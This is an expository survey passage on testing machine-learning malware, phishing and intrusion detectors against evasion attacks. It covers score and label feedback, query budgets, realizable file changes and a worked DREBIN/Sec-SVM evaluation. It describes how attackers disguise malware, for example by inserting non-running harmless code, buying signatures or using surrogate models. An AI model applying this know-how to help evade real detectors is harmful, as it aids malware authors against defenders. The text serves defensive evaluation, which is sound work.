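For many models, though, working out the weights is easier than trying every version. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns an output probability back into the detector's total. For the original file, ln(0.90/0.10) is 2.20, and with feature C added, ln(0.67/0.33) is 0.71. The difference of −1.49 matches C's weight of −1.5, apart from a small error caused by rounding the probabilities to two decimals.

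Each exact score gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) used such equations to copy models behind online prediction services. The five-feature detector has six unknowns (five weights and the bias), so six well-chosen queries would be enough. A linear detector with 10,000 features would take 10,001. Neural networks also give equations that an attacker can solve, at least approximately. Decision trees do not, but *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) notes that their confidence values still help an attacker tell which path an input took through the tree.

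Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box attackers as two ends of a scale measured in queries. Their attacker sees only labels but has unlimited computing power, and knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution but not the training set. They ask how many queries this attacker needs to have at least a 99% chance of causing at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could cause.

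Their answer is a lower limit. Consider any fixed rule for altering inputs, chosen before seeing the classifier, and let p be the highest chance that such a rule achieves the goal against a newly trained classifier. The number of queries q then satisfies

$$q \geq \log_2\frac{0.99}{p}$$

The answers to q yes-or-no queries can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced, and together the rules have to cover 99% of those classifiers. If p is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

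This is little protection, although the true number may be much higher than the limit. Głuch and Urbanke proved a stronger result for a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. They suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks may be much less secure against an attacker with limited queries.

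A score can give the attacker more information per query than a label. A label from a two-class detector carries at most one bit, while a probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits.

### What an attacker can do with labels alone

Labels become more informative near the threshold. Suppose the attacker removes feature B from the malicious file. This lowers the file's total to 1.0 and breaks the program, but the attacker can still use the file as a probe. Adding C lowers the total to −0.5 and changes the label, while adding D or E instead does not. The attacker learns from three labels that C is the most useful of the three features.

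*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) presents a label-only attack built around the distance to the threshold. Xu and colleagues had suggested that hiding the scores might make their own search infeasible. Dang and colleagues tested this with the same 500 seeds and the same two types of detector, changed to return only "accept" or "reject".

Their attack makes a series of random changes to a malware file and counts how many it takes before the detector accepts the file and how many before the malware stops working. If the detector accepts the file while the malware still works, the attacker has evaded detection. One typical seed stopped working after 42 changes, but Hidost accepted it only after 60. The attack uses the difference between the two counts as its own score and keeps the versions that score best.

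This attack also evaded both detectors for all 500 seeds. Dang and colleagues then made the task harder by lowering the thresholds, so that the detectors rejected more files, and by allowing at most about 2,500 queries per seed. The table gives the share of seeds for which each method found a disguise.

| Detector and threshold | Label-only search | Xu and colleagues' score-guided search | Random label-only search |
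|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 (normally 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.75 (normally 0) | 62% | 50% | 8% |

The label-only search measured how close each file was to breaking, whereas the score-guided search checked only whether the file still worked, so these results don't mean that labels are worth more than scores. To make the comparison fair, Dang and colleagues also turned off the score-guided search's ability to reuse changes that had worked on earlier seeds. An attacker who combined the scores with both counts could do at least as well as either method.

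Attackers can also save queries by practising on a surrogate detector. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to disguise Android malware. The program was rewarded for choices that worked against a surrogate, and so learned which pieces of harmless code to add and when to submit the result. They then tested it against a different detector that returned only labels, with at most 20 queries per malware sample.

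Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, the attack succeeded for an average of 78.8% of samples and used 7.4 queries on each. When the surrogate differed from the target only in its training samples, and shared its features, type of classifier and training period, the attack succeeded for 96.6% of samples and used 3.6 queries on each. Lowd and Meek's label-only search of 2005 needed hundreds of thousands of queries in some settings, but it started without a trained surrogate and was designed to find the smallest change that would evade detection.

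McFadden and colleagues also took two attacks that normally rely on the target's scores and gave them the surrogate's scores instead. With the same code to add and the same query limit, they succeeded for 61.5% and 56.6% of samples, compared with 59.4% for a program that chose its changes at random. Scores from a poorly matched surrogate therefore gave almost no advantage over random choice. The experiment does not show how much the target's own scores would have helped, because none of the attackers in these comparisons could see them.

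### A taxonomy of feedback, queries and data

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker has. In their taxonomy, auxiliary data is the data an attacker holds before the attack starts.

| Dimension | Levels, from least to most useful |
|---|---|
| Query access | none; can query and adapt |
| Feedback | label only; scores for the top few classes; scores for all classes |
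| Quality of auxiliary data | no overlap with the distribution of the target's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | too little to train a useful surrogate; enough |

They treat publicly available pretrained models separately, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from its training data without holding any of it.

In this taxonomy, Šrndić and Laskov's attacker had enough data to train a surrogate but used no feedback during the attack. Xu and colleagues' attacker had full scores and only a few harmless files. McFadden and colleagues' attacker had labels and a large collection of similar data. The taxonomy leaves out the attacker's knowledge of the features. Features are not secret for images but can be for malware and spam detectors, so anyone testing those detectors has to state this knowledge separately.

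The survey found large gaps in the research. No attack in it assumed that the attacker had plenty of data that only partly overlapped with the target's, although Suya and colleagues consider this the most relevant practical case. Only one attack was designed for a service that returns scores for just the top few classes, as commercial services commonly do.

They built a stronger attack for this setting and tested it with a limit of 100,000 queries, when the attacker could see only the top class and its score. It beat the existing attack but mostly lost to one that ignored the score and used only the label. Extra information cannot hurt the best possible attacker, so this result reflects the weakness of the available attacks. For a detector with two classes, seeing the top class and its score is equivalent to seeing both scores, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

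### What queries cost

An operator can limit how many queries each account may send, charge for them, or block accounts that behave suspiciously. Researchers usually count all queries equally, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that queries flagged as malicious should count for more when the target is a security system, because the operator may respond by slowing down or suspending the account. Existing label-only attacks sent many flagged queries, and Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions that sent 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer.

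Some of the new stealthy attacks needed many more queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which may be too expensive. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Scores can also reduce the number of flagged files an attacker has to send. In the five-feature example, an attacker could start with a harmless file that has none of the features and an output probability of 0.27. Adding C, D or E alone lowers that probability to 0.08, 0.13 or 0.21. The attacker gets the same ranking as before without sending any file that the detector flags. An attacker who sees only labels would get "harmless" for all of these files. To learn anything about the threshold, that attacker needs labels from both sides of it, so they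 have to send some files that the detector flags.

Operators can also look for attacks in the pattern of queries. Dang and colleagues pointed out that an attacker usually sends hundreds of similar files, so a detector that stores past queries might recognise the search. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) tests this idea for images against three label-only and two score-based attacks. It found that an earlier system, Blacklight, often raised false alarms over similar pictures, mostly stills from a camera. The 7.4 queries per sample in McFadden and colleagues' experiment would also give such a system far fewer queries to compare than a search that takes hundreds.

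### Withholding or coarsening the scores

Šrndić and Laskov remarked that the percentage PDFrate showed was more information than anyone needed for a decision. An operator could round the scores, add random noise to them or return only labels.

The effect of rounding depends on how far the file is from the threshold. With one decimal, the four probabilities in the five-feature example become 0.9 for the original and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with C, D and E. The attacker can no longer see that E helps, but can still see that C and D do. Rounding works much better for a file the detector is very sure about. If the original total were 8 instead of 2.2, adding C would change the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9985, and both round to 1.00 even with two decimals. The attacker would have to make several changes at once to change the rounded score.

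Noise is easier to remove if the detector draws new noise for each query. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, enough to hide the difference between D and E in many single probes. Averaging 25 answers for the same file reduces it to 0.01. The defence then works like a limit on queries, because each measurement takes 25 times as many.

Returning only labels removes more information. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, noted that labels reveal much less than probabilities and that real users are more likely to see labels. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, attackers without access to confidence values may need up to 100 times as many queries to copy a model. That could make an attack impractical if the operator also enforces a strict query limit.

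Restricting the target's answers does little against an attacker who barely needs them. Hosseini and colleagues tested an attacker who could not query the target at all, but had 100 labelled images of handwritten digits for training a surrogate and 50 more for checking it. When changes to the images were limited to 10% of the maximum possible, this attacker made the target give a chosen wrong label 66% of the time.

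In Xu and colleagues' study, the disguises the search found using Hidost's scores also worked against PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds (77.6%). An attacker who could read only Hidost's scores would therefore have evaded PDFrate for those seeds without querying it. Disguises found using PDFrate's scores worked against Hidost for only two seeds, probably because inserting pages and fonts hardly affects the structural features that Hidost uses.

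Withholding scores makes an attack harder but does not limit how successful it can be. An operator who returns only labels can still test the detector against an attacker who sees scores. If the simulated attack is strong enough, the resulting bound will hold even if the scores leak. Label-only searches have beaten score-guided ones in practice, so the tester should run both and use the larger drop in performance for each set of changes the attacker is allowed to make.

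## Setting what the attacker may change

A worst-case bound depends on the allowed changes as much as on the attacker's knowledge. The white-box attacker in the five-feature example knows every weight, but whether the malicious file gets through depends on what the tester lets the attacker do to it:

| Allowed changes | Lowest score the attacker can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature | 0.7 | caught |
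| Add two features | −0.2 | evades |
| Add two features, but not C | 1.0 | caught |
| Add any number of features | −0.5 | evades |
| Remove B and add one feature | −0.5 | evades |

To choose between these rows, the tester has to know whether the malware can run without feature B and how hard it is to add feature C. The tester can't learn either from the detector's weights.

### Distance between feature vectors

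Most published tests limit the attacker by distance. Let x be the original list of feature values (the feature vector), x′ the altered one, and δ = x′ − x the change. Three common measures are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad C(\delta) = \sum_i c_i\,|\delta_i|$$

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of features the attacker changes, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single feature, and C(δ) is the total cost if changing feature i by one unit costs c_i.

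A limit on how much any one feature can change suits images, where it lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. It is useless for yes-or-no features, because every change has a size of 1. Testers can limit the number of changed features instead, but this treats a feature that takes a minute to add like one that takes a month. A limit on total effort distinguishes between them if the tester can estimate the effort each change takes.

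For images, a small distance usually means that the altered picture looks like the original. Distance is a much less reliable measure of whether malware still works. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker can change the feature vector a great deal by inserting many instructions that do nothing, and the malware will still work. Removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF is a tiny change, but it may disable the attack.

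### Turning a feature vector into a working file

A feature-space attack changes the feature values directly. A real-input attack changes the file, message or network traffic itself, and the detector then extracts the features as usual. Tong and colleagues call an attack realizable if it can produce a real input that still serves the attacker's purpose.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why getting from the numbers to a file is hard. Several programs can have the same feature vector, some vectors match no program at all, and there is usually no formula for working back from a vector to a program. An attacker who has calculated the ideal vector still has to search for a program that comes close to it. The search has to respect four kinds of limits:

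- the changes the attacker has the means to make, such as adding code but not deleting it
- the behaviour that must survive, which the attacker has to check with tests because no general method can decide whether two programs behave alike
- plausibility, meaning that the result should look normal to a person who inspects it
- robustness to preprocessing, meaning that the change survives any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of unused code

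Keeping within these limits often changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. For example, a call to an operating-system function needs valid arguments and supporting code, which may add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these "side-effect features" and write them as η, so the finished file has the feature vector x + δ + η.

Suppose the five-feature detector had a sixth feature, F, with a weight of +0.4, and any working code that contains D also contains F. Adding only C and D would lower the score to −0.2, but in a real file, adding D also adds F, so the score is 0.2 and the detector catches the file. No other pair of additions gives a lower score, so a feature-space test that ignored F would report an evasion that the attacker cannot carry out.

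Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no allowed feature vector evades the detector, no real file can evade it either. This requires the allowed vectors to include every vector a real file could have, including those produced by side effects of modifying the file. The converse, that an evasive vector guarantees a real attack, holds only if the attacker can turn every allowed vector into a working file.

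They also built a real-input attack on Android malware detectors. Their white-box attacker copied pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, along with everything each piece needed, and made sure the copied code would never run. They estimated the side effects in advance by inserting each piece into a nearly empty app, and discarded pieces that made it look more malicious overall. Each piece could add at most one permission, and it could not be one that Android classes as dangerous.

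The attack targeted DREBIN, a linear detector with yes-or-no features such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it. The apps came from a collection of about 170,000 from 2017 and 2018. The attack started from malware each detector had caught, 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

| Detector | When the attack stops | Share of apps the software could build | Share of built apps that evaded |
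|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | just past the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | at a score typical of harmless apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | just past the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | at a score typical of harmless apps | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps that caused errors in FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool used to insert the code. If those apps count as failures, the rate falls to between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in FlowDroid, which an attacker might fix, so 100% is the safer figure for a worst-case estimate. They installed and started the altered apps on an emulator but could not test every function. They argue that the malicious behaviour survives because the added code never runs.

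Sec-SVM spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker must change more features, and the original Android evaluation measured effort by counting those changes. Pierazzi and colleagues found that this count overstated the protection. Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 changed features on average, but one piece of copied code can supply many of them, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. They also criticise an earlier Android study for limiting the attacker to 20 changed features. Under that limit, a test of Sec-SVM would probably have counted many of these apps as caught.

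Their own attack is also limited in this way, since it only adds harmless code to malware. They could have moved malicious code into harmless apps instead, but they would have needed a dataset with the malicious lines marked, whereas a malware author already knows which lines are malicious.

### Impossible inputs and missing attacks

As before, let Φ(x) be the set of feature vectors the tester allows, and let R(x) be the set the attacker could achieve with working inputs. If Φ(x) contains vectors outside R(x), the test may include evasions that nobody could carry out, which inflates the bound. If R(x) contains vectors outside Φ(x), a real attacker may do more damage than the test measured. The bound is safe, though perhaps too pessimistic, when Φ(x) contains all of R(x).

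Both errors can occur in the same test. Li and colleagues' white-box attack on a Windows malware detector allowed images that no working program could produce but left out the changes MalGuise makes.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, did not check either question. They tested three detectors on more than 1.2 million records of network traffic, each described by 30 features such as port numbers, packet lengths and timing. The attacks could change every feature by up to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations.

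At the smallest limit, a simple gradient attack reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, but the same altered records reduced a random forest's from 99.98% to 26.8%. At a limit of 0.1, a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to between 28% and 30%.

Nobody turned the altered records back into network traffic. One feature is a code for the protocol, such as TCP or UDP, and a value slightly above the code for TCP matches no protocol. The average packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest, and the number of packets per second must agree with the packet count and the duration. An attack that changes every feature separately can violate all these rules. Raj and colleagues write in their methods section that an attacker could "plausibly implement" changes of this size, but accept in their limitations section that the attacks "will still result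 in broken network packet samples".

The limit of 0.1 also excludes changes that may be easy to make. An attacker scanning a network could wait ten times as long between packets, which might move the timing features by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Raj and colleagues describe their white-box setting as giving an upper bound on vulnerability, but it does not cover this attacker. They also altered harmless traffic and counted it as an error when a detector mistook one kind of attack for another, so their figures are not detection rates.

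To find out which results carry over to a real network, a tester would have to generate the altered traffic, extract its features again and confirm that the attack still works on a test machine.

### Training a detector against the wrong changes

Defenders also use simulated attacks to train more robust detectors, so a poor choice of allowed changes can weaken the defence as well as the test. Tong and colleagues measured this for PDF malware. They repeatedly attacked a detector, added the resulting evasive examples to its training data as malware, and retrained it. They did this separately with a feature-space attack and with EvadeML, the search that Xu and colleagues developed for altering real PDF files. They then attacked every version with EvadeML, starting from 100 malicious files kept out of the retraining.

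The feature-space attack looks for the vector x that minimises

$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

where f(x) is the detector's score, x_M is the original malicious vector, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. A smaller λ gives the attacker more freedom.

In a third version, they stopped this attack from changing what they call conserved features. These are yes-or-no features, such as whether the file has an action that runs JavaScript when it opens, that an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. An automated procedure identified 4 to 8 of them for each detector. The table gives the share of the 100 files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

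| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack with conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 structural features) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (961 structural features) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Xu and colleagues evaded SL2013, which they called Hidost, with all 500 of their files. Tong and colleagues traced the difference in results to a bug in EvadeML that made it evaluate the wrong feature vectors.

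The ordinary feature-space attack was good enough for training PDFRate but not the two structural detectors. Retraining with it also noticeably lowered the detection rate of the numerical-feature version of PDFRate at false positive rates below 1.5%, and Hidost's detection rate fell similarly below 1%. Holding the conserved features fixed reduced this loss for the detectors with yes-or-no features. One likely reason is that retraining no longer trained the detector to recognise malware from which the attack had removed essential parts.

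Choosing the conserved features by hand gave mixed results. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features related to JavaScript, SL2013 withstood EvadeML for all 100 files, but Hidost did so for only 53. Statistical selection also did poorly. A linear detector trained to use only eight of SL2013's features kept three of the eight conserved ones, because a feature can help tell malware from harmless files without being necessary for the malware to work.

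Retraining with EvadeML worked well against EvadeML but often failed against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of these retrained detectors every time. Detectors trained with conserved features held fixed caught all of MalGAN's examples. Tong and colleagues did not turn these examples into PDF files, but argued that an attacker could by adding the corresponding objects. An evaluator who tested only with EvadeML would have reported a detection rate of 96% or more for detectors that MalGAN could evade completely. An attack that produces working files is not necessarily a worst-case test, because it may explore only a small part of what an attacker could do.

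Even the list of conserved features gave incomplete protection. Tong and colleagues wrote some PDF keywords in an equivalent form that PDFRate's feature extractor failed to recognise. The malware kept its essential parts, but the features that recorded them changed. A detector that used only the conserved features missed every file. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate, retrained with those features held fixed, still caught 98% because it could also use the other features.

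### Putting a price on each change

Conserved features divide changes into possible and impossible, but many possible changes take a lot of work. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) assigned each change a cost, using a standard dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features. Every feature has the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or 1 (typical of a legitimate site), and the attacker can only increase it. A change that takes up to a day has a cost of one unit, and one that takes several weeks has a cost of four.

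| Kind of feature | Examples | Cost of increasing by 1 | Cost of going from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | link addresses, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | length of domain registration | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of domain, amount of traffic | 4 | 8 |

They then calculated the minimum evasion cost of each phishing site, which is the lowest total cost of any set of changes that makes the classifier label it legitimate:

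$$\mathrm{MEC}(x) = \min\{\,C(x \to x') : f(x') = \text{legitimate}\,\}$$

An exact search found this minimum for 300 phishing sites that four different classifiers had all caught. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median evasion cost was 2 for all of them. Most of the changes were to a few low-cost features. The three changed most often accounted for 78% to 98% of all changes, depending on the classifier and the costs. For one classifier, these three described where the page's links led, its security certificate and how it handled forms.

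Adding hard-to-change features to a detector does little good if an easily changed one still decides the outcome. Allagan and colleagues tested a set of eight features, mostly infrastructure but including the certificate. The median evasion still took 2 units of effort, and nearly every lowest-effort evasion began with the certificate. When they also barred attackers from giving infrastructure features fully legitimate values, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers within the budget of 18 units. The median did not reflect this improvement because it covered only sites that could still evade detection.

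They chose the costs, so a median of 2 does not convert directly to money or hours. The top three features are a more reliable result than the median. Doubling the cost of surface changes raised the median to 4 but left the same three features at the top, though varying each cost at random by up to 20% did not change the median.

Allagan and colleagues prove that if a certain share of sites can evade a classifier with a single change of the lowest cost, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change. This is narrower than their conclusion that the lowest-cost changes available limit robustness whatever type of classifier the defender uses. The share depends on the classifier, so the proof does not rule out one that is more robust than the four they tested.

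No one built the altered phishing pages. A phishing form must send the victim's password to the attacker, and the search did not check whether a form with more legitimate feature values would still do so. The study also excluded attackers who add reassuring content or exploit errors in how the software reads a page. Allagan and colleagues argue that such attackers could only make evasion easier. This is true if every change the study allowed is possible on a working page.

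### Writing down the allowed changes

A tester can describe the allowed changes before running any attack:

1. List what must keep working and choose a test for each item. A phishing page, for example, must still collect passwords.
2. Go through the features and note whether the attacker can add, remove or buy each one. An attacker might buy an old domain, for example. A feature counts as fixed only if changing it breaks something on the list, and the tester should also check whether another way of writing the same content would hide it from the feature extractor.
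3. Make each change to some real inputs and extract their features again to find the side effects. Record which features change together.
4. Give each change a cost in days or money, and set a budget based on what a successful attack would be worth. If a cost is uncertain, use a range.
5. Build working versions of the most damaging inputs and run the tests from step 1. Report how many failed, and keep failures of the attack separate from crashes of the software that builds the inputs.
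6. List any changes left out because the tester's tools could not make them. A real attacker may have better tools.

For the five-feature detector, the description might look like this:

| Feature | What the attacker can do | Cost in days |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing, because the malware needs it | – |
| B | remove it by rewriting part of the program | 4 |
| C | buy it, as a trusted publisher's digital signature | 5 |
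| D | add it | 1 |
| E | add it | 1 |

With a budget of five days, the attacker's best option is to remove B and add D, which lowers the score to 0.1, and the detector still catches the file. With six days, the attacker can buy C and add D, or remove B and add both D and E. Either option lowers the score to −0.2 and evades detection. If stolen signatures became easier to buy and C took two days to obtain, evasion would take only three days, with no change to the detector.

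## A worked evaluation of an Android malware detector

A simulated attack on DREBIN, a well-known linear Android malware detector, can be proved to find the worst allowed changes. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) evaluated DREBIN in five attack scenarios. They then trained a version, Sec-SVM, that forces an attacker to make more changes.

### The detector and the data

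DREBIN examines an app without running it. It reads the app's manifest, which lists the app's components and the permissions and hardware it asks for. It also searches the compiled code for network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each item it finds becomes a yes-or-no feature, and the score is

$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$$

where x_k is 1 if the app has feature k and 0 if not, w_k is the feature's weight and b is the bias. The weights come from a support vector machine (SVM), a training method that tries to separate the two kinds of app by as wide a margin as possible.

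The dataset contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, labelled using VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and harmless if none did. Apps flagged by one to four scanners fit neither definition, so the test probably left out some of the hardest cases.

Demontis and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. In each run they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detector on half of them and gave the other half to the simulated attacker as surrogate data. The remaining 66,944 apps, about 64,000 harmless and 3,000 malicious, formed the test set. The researchers measured the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 640 false alarms per run.

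DREBIN found more than a million features in these apps. To save computing time, the researchers kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and harmless training apps, and this barely affected accuracy.

### Five attackers

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified malware | nothing | submits the app as it is |
| Commercial obfuscation | nothing | disguises the code with DexGuard |
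| Imitation | the features, plus 30,000 similar apps | makes the app's features more like those of harmless apps |
| Surrogate classifier | the same, plus the learning algorithm | trains an SVM and uses its weights |
| Full knowledge | everything, including the trained weights | uses the real weights |

None of these attackers sees DREBIN's scores or labels. DexGuard is a commercial tool that developers use to protect legitimate apps from reverse engineering. Its methods range from renaming parts of the code to encrypting most of it. Demontis and colleagues tested seven methods and combinations.

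The last three attackers follow the same procedure with different weights. The imitating attacker estimates each weight separately, as the share of malicious apps that have the feature minus the share of harmless apps that have it. For example, a feature found in 5% of malicious apps and 30% of harmless ones gets a weight of −0.25. Estimating weights separately ignores overlap between features, whereas an SVM might give little weight to a feature that mostly duplicates another.

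These three attackers could make a limited number of changes. In one version of the test, they could only add features. In the other, they could also remove features from the code, but not from the manifest, because an app needs its permissions to work. Removal is riskier than addition, since hiding a sensitive call may require other suspicious calls, and a mistake can crash the app. The researchers altered only the feature vectors, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues later built the modified apps.

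### Why sorting by weight finds the worst case

The attacker with full knowledge sorts the features by the absolute value of their weights and works down the list from the largest. If a feature has a negative weight and the app lacks it, the attacker adds it. If a code feature has a positive weight and the app has it, the attacker removes it when the rules allow removal. The attacker skips all other features and stops after m changes.

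If S is the set of changed features, the new score is

$$f(x') = f(x) - \sum_{k \in S} |w_k|$$

Each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the attacker changes. The best set of m changes is therefore the m with the largest reductions, because replacing any of them with a smaller one would lower the score less. Biggio and colleagues used the same method in 2014 to attack linear spam filters.

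The proof requires a linear score, features that the attacker can change independently, and a limit that counts all changes equally. Sorting can fail when some changes take longer than others. In the table of days per change for the five-feature detector, an attacker with five days who started with the largest weight that fit the limit would change C and reach a score of 0.7. Removing B and adding D would also fit within five days and would lower the score to 0.1.

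Under the 2017 rules, sorting with the real weights gives the exact worst-case degradation for the trained detector and its test set. The other two attackers sort estimated weights, so they can at most match this result.

One sort is also enough for every limit m, because the best m + 1 changes always include the best m. For each malicious app, a tester can subtract the reductions from the score, largest first, until it falls below the threshold, and count the changes. The detection rate at limit m is the share of malicious apps that need more than m changes.

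### Results

Without an attack, the best classifier in the comparison detected more than 96% of the malware, and both the standard SVM and Sec-SVM did slightly worse. Obfuscation with DexGuard never lowered detection below 90% for any classifier. An attacker with full knowledge of the standard SVM could cut its detection rate to 60% with two changes per app, while the same attack on Sec-SVM needed fifteen.

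Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement in the number of changes required. The increase from two changes to fifteen is a factor of 7.5, but the ratio could be different at other detection rates. Sec-SVM also did better against the attacker with a surrogate classifier.

### How capping the weights helps

Sec-SVM is trained in the same way as the standard classifier, except that every weight has to stay between a lower and an upper limit:

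$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\mathrm{lb}} \le w_k \le w^{\mathrm{ub}}$$

Here y_i is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a harmless one, C sets how much training errors count, and w^lb and w^ub are the lower and upper limits on the weights. The researchers tried limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in each direction and chose among them based on how well the detector identified malware both with and without an attack.

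If an attacker makes K changes, the average drop in the score per change is at most the average of the K largest absolute weights. That average can't exceed the largest absolute weight, so capping the weights limits how much each change can lower the score. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If an app scores 3.0 with both classifiers and the threshold is 0, two changes could be enough to evade the standard SVM, but evading Sec-SVM would take at least seven.

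A cap on the weights would be useless if training could make all the numbers smaller. Dividing the weights, bias and threshold by five would leave every decision the same, and the attacker would need as many changes as before. The training formula discourages this by penalising malicious apps that score below +1 and harmless apps that score above −1. To reach those scores with small weights, the classifier has to use many features.

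The cap also affected which changes worked best. Against the standard SVM, the most frequent change was adding a call that reads message text, a call found in only 2.4% of the malware. DREBIN lists this call as suspicious, but training gave it a weight that strongly favored classifying an app as harmless. Against Sec-SVM, the most frequent change was removing a call that identifies the phone's network operator, a call found in 46% of the malware. Removing features is usually harder than adding them, so fifteen changes may understate the extra work, although one piece of copied code can add many features at once.

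Biggio and Roli recount that spam-filter researchers had proposed spreading the weights before 2010, so that spammers would have to change more words. The 2017 comparison included a classifier of this older type, which averages 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features. It had the highest detection rate without an attack, but its largest weight was about 1, and it was less robust than Sec-SVM.

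Melis, Scalas and colleagues, from the same research group, tested the idea on five types of classifier and two datasets in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). Classifiers that relied evenly on many features tended to be more robust. The link was strong when the measure of a feature's importance took into account the app's own feature values, but unreliable when the measure used only the gradient, which for a linear classifier is the list of weights. Evenly spread weights are therefore not enough to show that a detector is robust, and the tester still has to run the attack.

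### Reading a curve of performance against attack strength

Biggio and Roli use the term "security evaluation curve" for a plot of performance against attack strength. For DREBIN, the horizontal axis is the number of features the attacker may change and the vertical axis is the detection rate. The left end of the curve shows performance without an attack. A steep fall means that most of the malware can evade detection with a few changes. If the curve passes 50% at eight changes, half the malware can evade detection with eight changes or fewer.

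A more recent benchmark gives several such curves. Sotgiu, Pintor, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues organised a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report results for their winning entry and several other detectors, including DREBIN and Sec-SVM. The detectors were trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. The simulated attacker knew the features and could query the detectors for scores without limit.

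| Detector | False positive rate | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| wAdvNet | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SAdvNet | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

wAdvNet and SAdvNet are neural networks trained on altered examples, and DeepTrust combines the two in a sequence.

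Without an attack, DREBIN detects 1.9 percentage points more malware than Sec-SVM, but at 25 changes Sec-SVM detects 14.5 points more. The benchmark has no measurements in between, so it does not show how many changes it takes for Sec-SVM to overtake DREBIN. In the 2017 results, Sec-SVM was already ahead at two changes, because the standard SVM's detection rate had fallen to 60% and Sec-SVM's did not fall that far until fifteen changes.

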